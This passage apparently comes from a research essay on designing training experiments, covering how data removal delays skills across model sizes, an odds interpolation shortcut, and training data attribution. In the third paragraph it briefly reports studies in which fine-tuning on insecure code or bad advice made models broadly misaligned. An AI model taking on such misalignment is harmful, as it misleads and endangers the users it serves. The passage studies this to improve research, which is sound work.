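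For skills, the effects of a training change in small models often predict its effects in larger ones. Marosi and Antal measured how much removing part of the training signal delayed a skill in models with 60 million to one billion parameters. They used this to predict the delay for six skills in models with seven billion parameters, with a small mean error of 0.058 on the scale of the loss. They started from the progress of a large model trained on the full signal and added the delay measured in small models, rather than predicting how good the large model would be. A similar test for dispositions would train the large model under the old design, then check whether changing the design shifts its behaviour as much as it does in small models.

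They also found a shortcut that could save runs within a grid. For the chess skill, a model that kept a share f of the training signal could be predicted from one that kept all of it and one that kept none:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0),

where the odds are the probability of a legal move divided by the probability of an illegal one. The prediction was very accurate for this skill and reasonably good for country capitals in the seven-billion-parameter models. It was much less accurate for skills in other domains, including the board game Othello and chemical formulas, so researchers would have to test it on a few intermediate sizes before leaving out the rest.

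Dispositions may transfer less well from small models to large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in open models with more than 200 billion parameters, so a pilot on small models could have missed the effect. But bad advice made much smaller Qwen models misaligned, so small models may be usable if the researchers choose data that affect them strongly. Even then, the pilot might rank the designs incorrectly, because early reflections helped far more in the larger of the two models that Minder and colleagues tested.

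Training data attribution could reduce the number of runs further. Researchers could score thousands of candidate examples, as Paulo and colleagues did with bad advice, and train only on the most promising sets. Nishida and colleagues estimate influence from versions of the model saved during a single run, which could suggest when a given kind of text has the most effect. In a small model, their estimates had a correlation with exact calculations of 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late, so the method is weaker early in training, the period that matters most for claims about early values.

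Neither method shows what would happen under a different design. Nishida and colleagues' scores also depend on the end point. When they replaced the final model with a version from about a fifth of the way through training, the rankings tended to reverse. Changing the order of the data also changes the end point, so scores from one run can suggest a better order, but researchers would have to train new models with several seeds to test it.
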